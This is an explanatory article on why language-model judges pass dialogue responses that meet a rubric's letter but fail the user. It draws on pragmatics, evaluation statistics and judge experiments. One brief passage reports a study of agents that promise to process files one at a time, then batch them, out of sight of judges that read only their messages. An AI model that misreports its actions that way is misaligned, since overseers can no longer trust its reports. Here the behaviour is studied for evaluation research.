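# Why language-model judges miss dialogue responses that follow the instructions but fail the user

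## What a language-model judge does and what it means to comply but fail

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads another system's response and returns a verdict or a score. Developers of chatbots, booking agents and customer-service assistants rely on judges because their systems produce far more conversation than people could read. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper critical of the practice, describes developers using judges to measure a model's performance, improve it during training, and label or generate data. A judge's consistent mistakes can therefore carry over into the next model.

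Most judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A response is technically compliant when it meets every requirement as the instruction, policy or rubric literally states it. It is a pragmatic failure when it is wrong given what the user meant, assumed or needed in that conversation. A response can be both, and if the judge passes it, that is a missed failure.

### How a judge works

Mechanically, a judge is an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

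$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the material to assess, and *C* is the context around it (the instructions and, in a dialogue, the conversation history). The operator ⊕ joins the two into one input, from which the model generates the evaluation *E*. A judge of this basic kind can use only *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. If neither *x* nor *C* contains a restaurant's closing time, the judge has to guess it or evaluate *x* without it.

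When a language model judges a dialogue, its prompt usually contains the conversation so far, the response to be assessed, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer already known to be good. The output may be a number on a scale, a yes or no for each criterion, or a choice between candidates, often with a written explanation. An automated rule, called the gate, then turns the judge's output into a decision about whether a response or a whole release passes. A gate may use the score and discard the explanation.

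Language-model judging took its present form in 2023. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE scored a text by its word overlap with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended questions with many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 and other models judge chatbots' answers to 80 two-turn questions, and compared the verdicts with those of 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students.

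That study distinguished two ways of judging that are still standard. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response by itself. In pairwise comparison, it compares two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments when there are many systems, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. But it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

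Pairwise comparison can also hide pragmatic failures, because it ranks two responses without establishing whether either is good. If both send the user to a closed restaurant, the judge still picks the one with the more charming tone. Gu and colleagues describe a four-option version that includes a tie between two bad answers, which at least lets the judge record that both failed.

A reference answer can greatly help a judge when a question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with the candidate answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when it was told to work out the solution before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then shown that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when asked it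 alone, so the candidate answers had misled it. Dialogue rarely offers such a clear reference, since many different replies may serve the user equally well.

In dialogue, a judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the conversation each prompt shows. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn exchange across two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier response and sometimes judged against the wrong text. Showing the complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. Seeing the whole conversation matters most for cross-turn failures, which can be detected only by comparing two or more turns.

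Even a judge that sees everything may not apply the rubric as its author meant it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which models often followed their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Chehbouni and colleagues also borrow the social sciences' distinction between reliability, which is consistency across repeated measurements, and validity, which is measuring what one set out to measure. A judge meant to measure usefulness is reliable but not valid if it passes the same useless response every time.

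### What people mean beyond what they say

Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that deals with meaning in context, supplies the vocabulary for these failures. The philosopher H. P. Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates" by saying it. Listeners can recover the second from the first, Grice argued, because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. The cooperative principle asks each participant to contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under it Grice placed four groups of maxims:

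- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice's maxims have counterparts outside speech. To illustrate Relation, he says that someone mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later.

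One of Grice's examples closely resembles the failures that judges miss. A stranded driver says the car is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that it might. Suppose the passer-by knows the garage closed an hour ago. The reply is still true. Grice noted that what is said may be true while what is implicated is false, so checking the reply against the facts will not expose the problem.

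Indirect requests are a second case in which the literal words differ from what the speaker means. A traveller who asks "Can you tell me when the last train leaves?" has literally asked about someone's ability, so "Yes" is a correct answer to the words. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark built on work by the philosopher John Searle and treated such questions as having a chain of meanings. Here, the traveller asks about ability and, through that question, requests the time. Clark's rule was that an expected reply must deal with at least the last meaning in the chain. "It leaves at 11:52" is enough because giving the time also shows the ability to give it, while "Yes, I can" leaves the request for the time unanswered.

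Clark tested the account by having a caller phone local shops. Of 30 merchants asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", none answered only yes, and 97% gave just the time. When the caller asked another 30 "Do you close before seven tonight?", also to learn the closing time, 13% gave only a yes or no, 57% answered and added the time, and 27% gave just the time. So a literal answer is inadequate for some requests and debatable for others, and a judge that marked every literal answer as a failure would also be wrong fairly often.

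The third idea is presupposition. An older definition, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker traces to P. F. Strawson, made it a relation between sentences. For example, "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, because otherwise the sentence is neither true nor false. Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, instead defined a speaker's presuppositions as whatever the speaker takes for granted in the conversation, including "implicit directions about how a request should be fulfilled". Once someone has asserted something, that person may take it for granted until somebody denies, challenges, retracts or forgets it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, described presupposing as treating something as background information that the participants share. Users of dialogue systems constantly rely on this when they mention a fact once and do not repeat it.

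Computer scientists ran into this problem long before chatbots. In the late 1970s, Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* imagined a user who asks a database which students failed a certain course in spring 1977 and gets the reply "Nil". The user then learns that nobody failed the course and that nobody passed it, and only on the fourth question finds out that the course wasn't given that term. Kaplan called this stonewalling, which means giving limited, precise answers that don't address the questioner's larger goals and beliefs. When a query returned nothing, Kaplan's own system, CO-OP, broke the query into its connected parts and checked whether each part matched anything. Someone asking which students got Fs in linguistics courses could then learn that the database held no linguistics courses.

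Current language models make a similar, well-known mistake. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Such replies can look excellent. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that give numbered reasons in a friendly tone. One ends by offering further help, and the other mentions that a person with mobility issues might drive.

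*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the preference in seven open-weight models, using six phrasings of the car wash question and of two similar scenarios. Six of the models favored walking on every car wash phrasing and got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three scenarios. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving, which suggests that the models were giving the distance too much weight and the purpose of the trip too little. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports the opposite error. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, tended to answer as if a hidden requirement applied even after the researchers had removed it. These results concern how models answer questions, and how well they grade other systems' answers needs separate tests.

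### A table near the airport

In an invented example, a user tells a travel assistant that their flight lands at 11 pm on Friday. A few turns later, after discussing luggage, the user asks for a restaurant table near the airport for after the flight. The assistant replies, "Certainly! The Harbour Grill is a five-minute drive from the airport and is open on Friday until 10:30 pm. Shall I book you a table?"

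The judge has a rubric with five lines, and the response goes through them as follows.

1. *Names one restaurant.* It names the Harbour Grill and no other. Pass.
2. *The restaurant is near the airport.* It is five minutes away by car. Pass.
3. *The restaurant is open on that date.* It opens on Friday. Pass.
4. *The response is under 50 words.* It has 25. Pass.
5. *The tone is polite.* The assistant says "Certainly!" and offers to book. Pass.

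That is full marks for a restaurant that closes half an hour before the plane touches down.

The third line is the weak point. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted the restaurant to be open when the user could get there, and used "on that date" as a stand-in. If a flight lands at two in the afternoon, a restaurant open that day will usually be open when the user can get there, so the line may work well for months and fail only on late arrivals.

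Grice's garage example shows why the response is wrong even though every statement in it is true. Offering a restaurant in answer to this request implicates that the user could eat there after landing. To see that this is false, a reader has to compare the closing time with the landing time and know that passengers need a while to leave an airport. The landing time is common ground in Stalnaker's sense because the user mentioned it earlier and "afterwards" refers back to it. A judge that sees only the last exchange can't tell what time "afterwards" refers to.

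Small changes to the example show how this differs from other defects. Listing three restaurants would have broken a rule, which a judge could detect from the response and the rubric alone. Claiming that the Harbour Grill serves until 1 am would have been a factual error, which a judge could catch by looking up the opening hours. Recommending a place that really is open until 1 am, but curtly or with a paragraph about the history of the harbor, would have been a fault of style, and the user would still have gotten dinner. The original response is worded well enough and its facts are correct, but the recommendation doesn't fit this user's evening.

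Whether a response is a pragmatic failure or a rule violation depends on what the rubric contains. If the rubric included "open when the user can reach it", the same response would break a rule. Adding a criterion like this addresses a failure that somebody has already noticed, but it helps less with new ones, because the rubric's author would have to foresee each circumstance. For example, the user may have mentioned a shellfish allergy ten turns earlier or be travelling with a sleeping toddler.

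The better response can also score lower on a literal rubric. Suppose nothing near the airport serves food after 11 pm. The most useful reply would tell the user so, and perhaps suggest eating before the flight. Kaplan called this kind of reply a corrective indirect response. It fails the first line of the rubric because it names no restaurant, while the Harbour Grill reply passes all five.

A judge can pass the Harbour Grill response for four reasons, each of which needs a different fix. It may have both times in its prompt and still miss the conflict. It may lack one of the times, because its prompt omits the turn with the landing time or the response omits the closing hour. It may detect the conflict but have no category to record it under, since the response satisfies all five lines as written. Or it may describe the conflict accurately in its explanation, but the gate uses only the five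 passes. The verdict is the same in all four cases, so a count of missed failures cannot distinguish them.

### Measuring what a judge catches

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels of which responses are defective. They commonly use three measures. Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the human labels. Recall is the share of defective responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes.

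Suppose two judges each grade 100 responses, 10 of which are defective. Judge A passes all 100. Judge B flags 8 of the defective responses but also wrongly flags 12 of the 90 acceptable ones.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (matching verdicts out of 100) | 90 of 100 = 90% | 86 of 100 = 86% |
| Recall (flagged out of 10 defective) | 0 of 10 = 0% | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| Specificity (passed out of 90 acceptable) | 90 of 90 = 100% | 78 of 90 = 87% |

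Judge A has the higher agreement but caught none of the failures. It would score the same 90% if it accepted every response without reading it. Its agreement is high because most responses are acceptable, and the rarer the failures, the higher a judge that ignores them will score. A developer who sees only the agreement figures would pick Judge A. Judge B also has a drawback, since 12 of its 20 flags are false alarms that somebody has to read. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does.

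Language-model judges became popular partly because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict flipped with the order of the answers. With both included, they fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two systems were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could approximate people's overall preferences between chatbots. But the labelers chose the better of two answers and did not mark individual answers as defective, so recall can't be calculated from their votes.

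## What theory says about the limits of a judge

Judge A, which passed all 100 responses, agreed with people 90% of the time but caught none of the failures. Mathematical work on evaluation explains how far such a judge can mislead and identifies two limits that apply to any judge model. The first applies when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, and the second when the judge's prompt leaves out information that the right verdict depends on.

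### Agreement and bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give each response two scores. The true score *s* is 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 if it is defective. The judge's score *s̃* is 1 if the judge passes the response and 0 if it flags it. Three numbers then describe how a judge treats one evaluated model:

- *b* is the share of the model's responses that are truly acceptable.
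- *p* is the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes, which is its specificity.
- *q* is the share of defective responses that the judge flags, which is its recall.

Agreement, AG, adds up the two ways of being right:

$$\text{AG} = bp + (1-b)q$$

Judge bias, JB, is the pass rate that the judge reports minus the true one. Missed failures push it up and false alarms push it down:

$$\text{JB} = (1-b)(1-q) - b(1-p)$$

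For Judge A, *b* = 0.9, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Its agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and its bias is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so its estimated pass rate is 100% when the true rate is 90%. Judge B, which caught 8 of the 10 failures and raised 12 false alarms, has a bias of 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.1. Its estimate is 80%, so both judges are off by 10 percentage points.

A judge with no bias may still be useless. Suppose 90% of responses are good, and a judge ignores their content and passes 90% of them at random. Its pass rate is correct on average because its missed failures and false alarms cancel out, but its verdict on any one response gives no information about whether that response is good.

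Dorner and colleagues show that agreement puts only a loose limit on bias. If agreement *r* is at least *b*, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r*. Judge A's bias is this large because all its disagreements are missed failures. A judge might also overrate one model by 1 − *r* and underrate another by the same amount, so its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 20 percentage points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would take more than 99% agreement for every model.

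That is a worst case, though. In one of the paper's simulations, a judge chose the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked models almost perfectly, because its mistakes didn't favor any of them. For ranking, the number of errors a judge makes matters less than whether they fall evenly on the models.

Recent measurements suggest that a judge's errors often fall unevenly across the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarizes a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which in the notation above is *p* + *q* − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, like Judge A. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar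 gap, with a *J* of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's.

Even on mathematics questions, where the judges treated the two models more alike, the raw pass rates from one judge, Mistral Large, put the models in the wrong order, showing a 4.6-point gap when the true gap was 0.3 points in the other direction. A 0.3-point gap is too small to rely on, but a developer who saw only the judge's figures would not know the gap was that small.

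### How a better model can get a worse score

A judge can do more than blur a ranking. Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which it turns the ranking upside down.

Suppose a judge grades a test of yes-or-no questions by answering each one itself and checking whether the evaluated model gave the same answer. Suppose also that every evaluated model is strictly better than the judge, meaning that it gets right everything the judge gets right and some other questions too. All the models pass on the questions the judge gets right. On the questions the judge gets wrong, a model that answers correctly fails, and a model that answers incorrectly passes because there is only one wrong answer to give.

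So if *a* is the judge's accuracy and *b* is the model's, the model's score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{s}] = a + (1 - b)$$

The more often a model is wrong, the higher it scores. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a model that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 85%.

Complete reversal depends on those strict assumptions. Two wrong models may disagree with each other when a question has four possible answers, and real models are rarely better than a judge on every question. But milder versions occur. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to supply the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was right on 79% of the questions, and the resulting ranking of the ten leading models was badly out of order.

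The result doesn't apply directly to judges of dialogue, because they seldom grade by matching a response against their own answer. But it suggests that a judge that would itself tell the user to walk to the car wash might pass every model that recommends walking and flag the one that recommends driving.

### Combining a judge with human labels

If the bias differs from model to model, evaluators can measure it for each model with a small set of human labels and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this idea for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions.

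A pass rate is simple to correct. Say a judge passes 95% of 10,000 conversations. People then grade another 200, chosen at random. The judge passes 188 of these (94%), and the people accept 174 (87%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the system is 95 − 7 = 88%. Human labels alone would have given 87%. The corrected figure is slightly higher because the judge passed 94% of the sample but 95% of the 10,000, which suggests that the sampled conversations were a little worse.

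This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the sample measures the same bias that it removes. What a good judge adds is precision. To see how much, let *n* be the number of human-labeled responses, and suppose the judge has graded so many others that its overall pass rate *μ̃* is practically exact. A flexible form of the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{s} + \lambda\,(\tilde{\mu} - \bar{\tilde{s}})$$

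Here $\bar{s}$ is the human pass rate in the sample, $\bar{\tilde{s}}$ is the judge's pass rate in the same sample, and *λ* is how much weight the judge gets. With *λ* = 0, evaluators ignore the judge, and *λ* = 1 gives the calculation above. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(s,\tilde{s}) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\tilde{s})\right]$$

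This is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*s*, *s̃*) / Var(*s̃*). Putting that value back in gives

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and the judge's scores. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(*s*)/*n*. Adding the judge therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

*ρ*² is the share of human labels that the judge saves. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a version of it to rank automatic metrics for machine translation. A metric that scores 0.4 lets evaluators reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human labels. Because the correlation is squared, even a judge whose scores correlate negatively with human labels would save labels.

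Gao and colleagues also compared translation systems without the correction, using only scores from a language-model metric called GEMBA. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. With the correction, about 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

There is a ceiling on these savings. Dorner and colleagues proved that if

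$$0.5 \le \text{AG} \le b$$

then *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each human label. No number of extra verdicts gets around this. The theorem has several other conditions:

- Both the human scores and the judge's scores are pass or fail.
- The responses that people label are a random sample, independent of the judge's scores.
- The estimate is unbiased.
- The method treats the judge as a black box, so it doesn't use the content of a prompt to predict where the judge will err.

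Under these conditions, no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

The condition AG ≤ *b* can be read as "the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task". This reading is exact in yes-or-no classification, where agreement equals the judge's own accuracy, but looser in dialogue. If 98% of an assistant's responses are acceptable, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people on 98% of them or fewer, even if the judge would be better at conversation than the assistant. When failures are rare, the limit probably applies to most judges.

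For pass-or-fail scores, the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{b(1-b)(p+q-1)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

where *m* is the share of responses that the judge passes. The table applies this to Judges A and B, to the random judge from before (C) and to a fourth judge, D, which flags all 10 defective responses and also 10 of the 90 acceptable ones. All four meet the condition on agreement.

| Judge | Recall (*q*) | Specificity (*p*) | Agreement | Bias | *ρ*² | Value of each human label |
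|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | +0.10 | none | × 1 |
| B: catches 8 of 10 | 80% | 87% | 86% | −0.10 | 0.25 | × 1.33 |
| C: passes 90% at random | 10% | 90% | 82% | 0 | 0 | × 1 |
| D: catches all 10 | 100% | 89% | 90% | −0.10 | 0.44 | × 1.8 |

(Judge A's correlation is undefined because its verdict never changes.)

Judges A and D have the same agreement and biases of the same size, but one catches none of the failures and the other catches all of them.

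The theorem limits how precisely a weaker judge can help estimate an average, so such a judge can't save more than half the labels. It doesn't show that a weaker judge must miss a stronger model's failures. Judge D satisfies the theorem's conditions and has a recall of 100%. In fact, the proof comes closest to the ceiling of two with judges of this kind, which miss no failures and err only by raising false alarms. Only experiments can show whether a particular judge would notice that the Harbour Grill closes before the plane lands.

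Judges can exceed the ceiling if they are better than the models they grade. If a judge makes at least half as many errors as the evaluated model, the ceiling rises from two to four, and it keeps rising as the judge makes fewer errors. Dorner and colleagues point out that this could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge.

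In the paper's own tests, which used models from 2024, savings above a factor of two were rare. On MMLU the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions from Zheng and colleagues, the factor sometimes approached two but never reached it. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the strongest models.

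Evaluators could also try to get around this limit by sorting responses into groups by the judge's score and sampling from each group for human labeling, instead of sampling uniformly from all responses. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. Once they had sorted the responses into ten groups, also correcting the estimate with the scores reduced its squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests, because sorting had already used most of the information in the scores.

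Sampling some groups more heavily than others sometimes helped more, but Liu and colleagues found that it can increase the error when people's opinions vary despite the judge's confident scores. This matters for missed failures because an evaluator who collects few labels on responses that the judge confidently passes will collect few on cases like the Harbour Grill.

### When two conversations look the same to the judge

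These limits apply whatever the judge reads. Its input can also make the right verdict impossible to work out, however capable the judge is.

In one version of the airport conversation, the user's flight lands at 7 pm on Friday, and in another it lands at 11 pm. Both users then discuss luggage and ask, in the same words, for a table at a restaurant near the airport after the flight. Both get the same reply, which recommends the Harbour Grill and gives its closing time as 10:30 pm. The reply is fine for the first user but useless to the second, who lands after the restaurant has closed.

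If the judge sees only the rubric and the last exchange, its two inputs are identical. If it always gives the same verdict for the same input, it must be wrong about one of the two users. If its verdicts vary from run to run, it still passes both replies with the same probability, *r*. On such pairs its specificity is *r* and its recall is 1 − *r*, so they always add up to 1 and Youden's *J* is zero. Changing *r* can lower the rate of missed failures only by raising the rate of false alarms by the same amount.

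Information theory has a general statement of this, called the data-processing inequality. Suppose *X* is the whole situation, *Y* is the part of it that reaches the judge, and *Z* is a verdict that depends on *X* only through *Y*. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Processing *Y* can lose information about *X* but never add any. A stronger model, a clearer rubric, more reasoning or a vote among ten judges are all ways of processing *Y*. Adding the turn with the landing time changes *Y* itself.

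Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turn the argument into a condition for what a judge needs to see. Let *w* be everything a reply was supposed to respect, let *h*(*w*) be the version of it that reaches the judge, and let *a*(*y*, *w*) be the correct verdict on a reply *y*. Then *h* is adequate if

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \quad \text{for every } y$$

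In words, two situations may look the same to the judge only if every possible reply deserves the same verdict in both.

A judge can meet the condition without seeing the whole conversation. A summary could drop the discussion of luggage, and perhaps round the landing time to the nearest quarter of an hour, without affecting any verdict. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every reply *y*. A summary that keeps the landing time is enough to judge whether the Harbour Grill's hours suit the user. But if the assistant recommends an oyster bar instead, the judge also needs the remark about a shellfish allergy from ten turns earlier. Anyone who shortens the conversation before seeing the reply has to guess which details will matter.

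Kumar and colleagues reached this condition through cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They are careful not to overstate what the theory supports. They did not calculate any information quantities, and most of their numerical predictions from the theory failed, although their measurements of judges with and without source material showed a large effect. The argument establishes that a judge can't separate identical inputs. Measurements are needed to determine how often real inputs are identical in this way and how much that lowers accuracy.

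Besides earlier turns, a judge can also lack a record of what an agent did. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) applies the inequality to AI agents that a user has told to open fifty files one at a time. An agent may promise to do so and then process all the files in a single batch. The log of its actions shows whether it complied, but a judge that reads only the agent's messages may see the same text either way.

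Shin concludes that no reader, human or machine, can detect the problem from text alone. This goes further than the inequality, which implies only that a judge can't extract more information than the text contains. In Shin's own preliminary test, six language models that read only the text sorted sessions into three categories with an average accuracy of 40% to 53%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The text apparently contained some evidence of the problem, though not much.

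### What the judge already knows

The inequality assumes that all of the judge's information about the case comes from its input. A language model also has information from training, which Kumar and colleagues count as a second channel, though a partial and unreliable one.

This channel works best for public facts. If the assistant had claimed that the Harbour Grill serves until 1 am, a judge might have learned the real closing time in training and could then flag the reply even without the opening hours in the judge's prompt. It might also have learned last year's hours, or confuse the restaurant with another of the same name. The judge's explanation could sound equally sure in each case.

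Background knowledge can at most improve a judge's guess about facts specific to one conversation, such as when this user's flight lands, because no training data contains them. A judge trained on data showing that many Friday flights arrive late may flag a reply that recommends a restaurant closing at 10:30. But that pattern applies equally to both users, so the judge can catch the failure for the user landing at 11 pm only by also wrongly flagging the reply to the user landing at 7 pm.

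The same loss can happen after the judge finishes. If the judge describes the conflict in its explanation but the gate uses only the five passes, the gate receives the same input as it would for a good recommendation, so it can't detect the conflict.

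## Experiments on whether a judge must be able to do the task it grades

A judge can have every relevant fact in its prompt and still be unable to work out what a correct response would be. The case in which better models get worse scores is an extreme example, because that judge answered each question itself and failed any model that answered correctly when the judge was wrong. Real judges also read the response, and checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one, so it is unclear how much a judge's inability to do the task matters. Most experiments on this use questions with definite answers so that researchers can test whether the judge can answer them.

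### Questions the judge gets wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had the same models answer questions and grade answers to them. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and worked with specialists to write 160 new ones about business and finance, all in two-turn conversations. Six models answered the 200 questions. Three analysts with finance-related degrees then marked each of the 1,200 responses against a human-written answer. A response with any mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

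Five of the six models then served as judges. Krumdick and colleagues compared their verdicts with the analysts' using Cohen's *κ*, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement that two graders would reach if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. Judge A passed everything and agreed with people 90% of the time, but its *p_e* is also 90%, so its *κ* is 0. Judge B has a *κ* of 0.46 despite its lower agreement.

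The table shows *κ* for three of the judges when they graded one response at a time, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | *κ* with no reference | *κ* with judge's answer as reference | *κ* with human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
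| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all five judges did worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly, although the difference was small for Yi 1.5 34B. The drop was also large in pairwise comparison, where the judge had to pick the correct response out of two, with GPT-4o's *κ* falling from 0.78 to 0.30.

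The questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be hard ones, so their answers might be harder to grade for other reasons too. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4o could grade these answers well once it had a correct, human-written reference. Its *κ* on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.16 to 0.81, which is higher than on the questions it had got right. The estimates have an error of about 0.13 either way, but the improvement is much larger than that.

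Good references also let a small judge outperform a large one. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B had a *κ* of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the others. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o had a *κ* of 0.52 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.13 on the others. GPT-4o was much better at the task itself, answering 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 46% for Qwen.

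### How a shared mistake gets approved

A judge may grade a calculation by solving the problem itself and comparing its result with the response. If the judge and the evaluated model make the same mistake, their results match, and the judge treats the match as evidence that the response is correct. A response without the mistake then looks wrong to the judge because it doesn't match the judge's result.

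A reference answer that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench shows how small such a mistake can be. The question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area formula has two terms of −3, which add up to −6 and give an area of 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, so its terms canceled, and it concluded that the points lie on a line and the area is 0. A judge that relies on this reference would pass a response with the same error and fail a correct one. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references they examined were wrong or inconsistent.

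A judge is especially likely to share a mistake when it grades its own response. On average, the judges in *No Free Labels* marked more incorrect responses as correct when they had written the responses themselves. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or only its own, and smaller when it had a human-written one.

Asking a judge to solve the problem first is a limited safeguard, because it can't supply knowledge that the judge doesn't have. It worked well in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. In pairwise comparison, however, GPT-4o's own answers raised its *κ* from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

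The same thing could happen in dialogue that involves no calculation. A judge that would overlook the 11 pm landing when recommending a restaurant may well rate the Harbour Grill as a sensible choice. But recognizing a pragmatic failure may draw on different abilities from avoiding one, so experiments need to test this separately in dialogue.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* on the assumption that if a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions with mixed results. This gave them 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style.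 Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing.

Part of GPT-4o's poor result comes from how Tan and colleagues selected the questions. They chose questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, which they acknowledge may make the test disproportionately hard for that model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how a current judge would do on the same pairs. The method is easier to update, since researchers can collect new pairs from questions that a current model answers inconsistently.

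JudgeBench also leaves out the failures that matter most in dialogue. Tan and colleagues rank a judge's priorities as following the instructions, then being factually and logically correct, then style. On a literal reading, the Harbour Grill reply satisfies all three, so a judge could get every JudgeBench pair right and still pass that reply.

### Judges that pass almost everything

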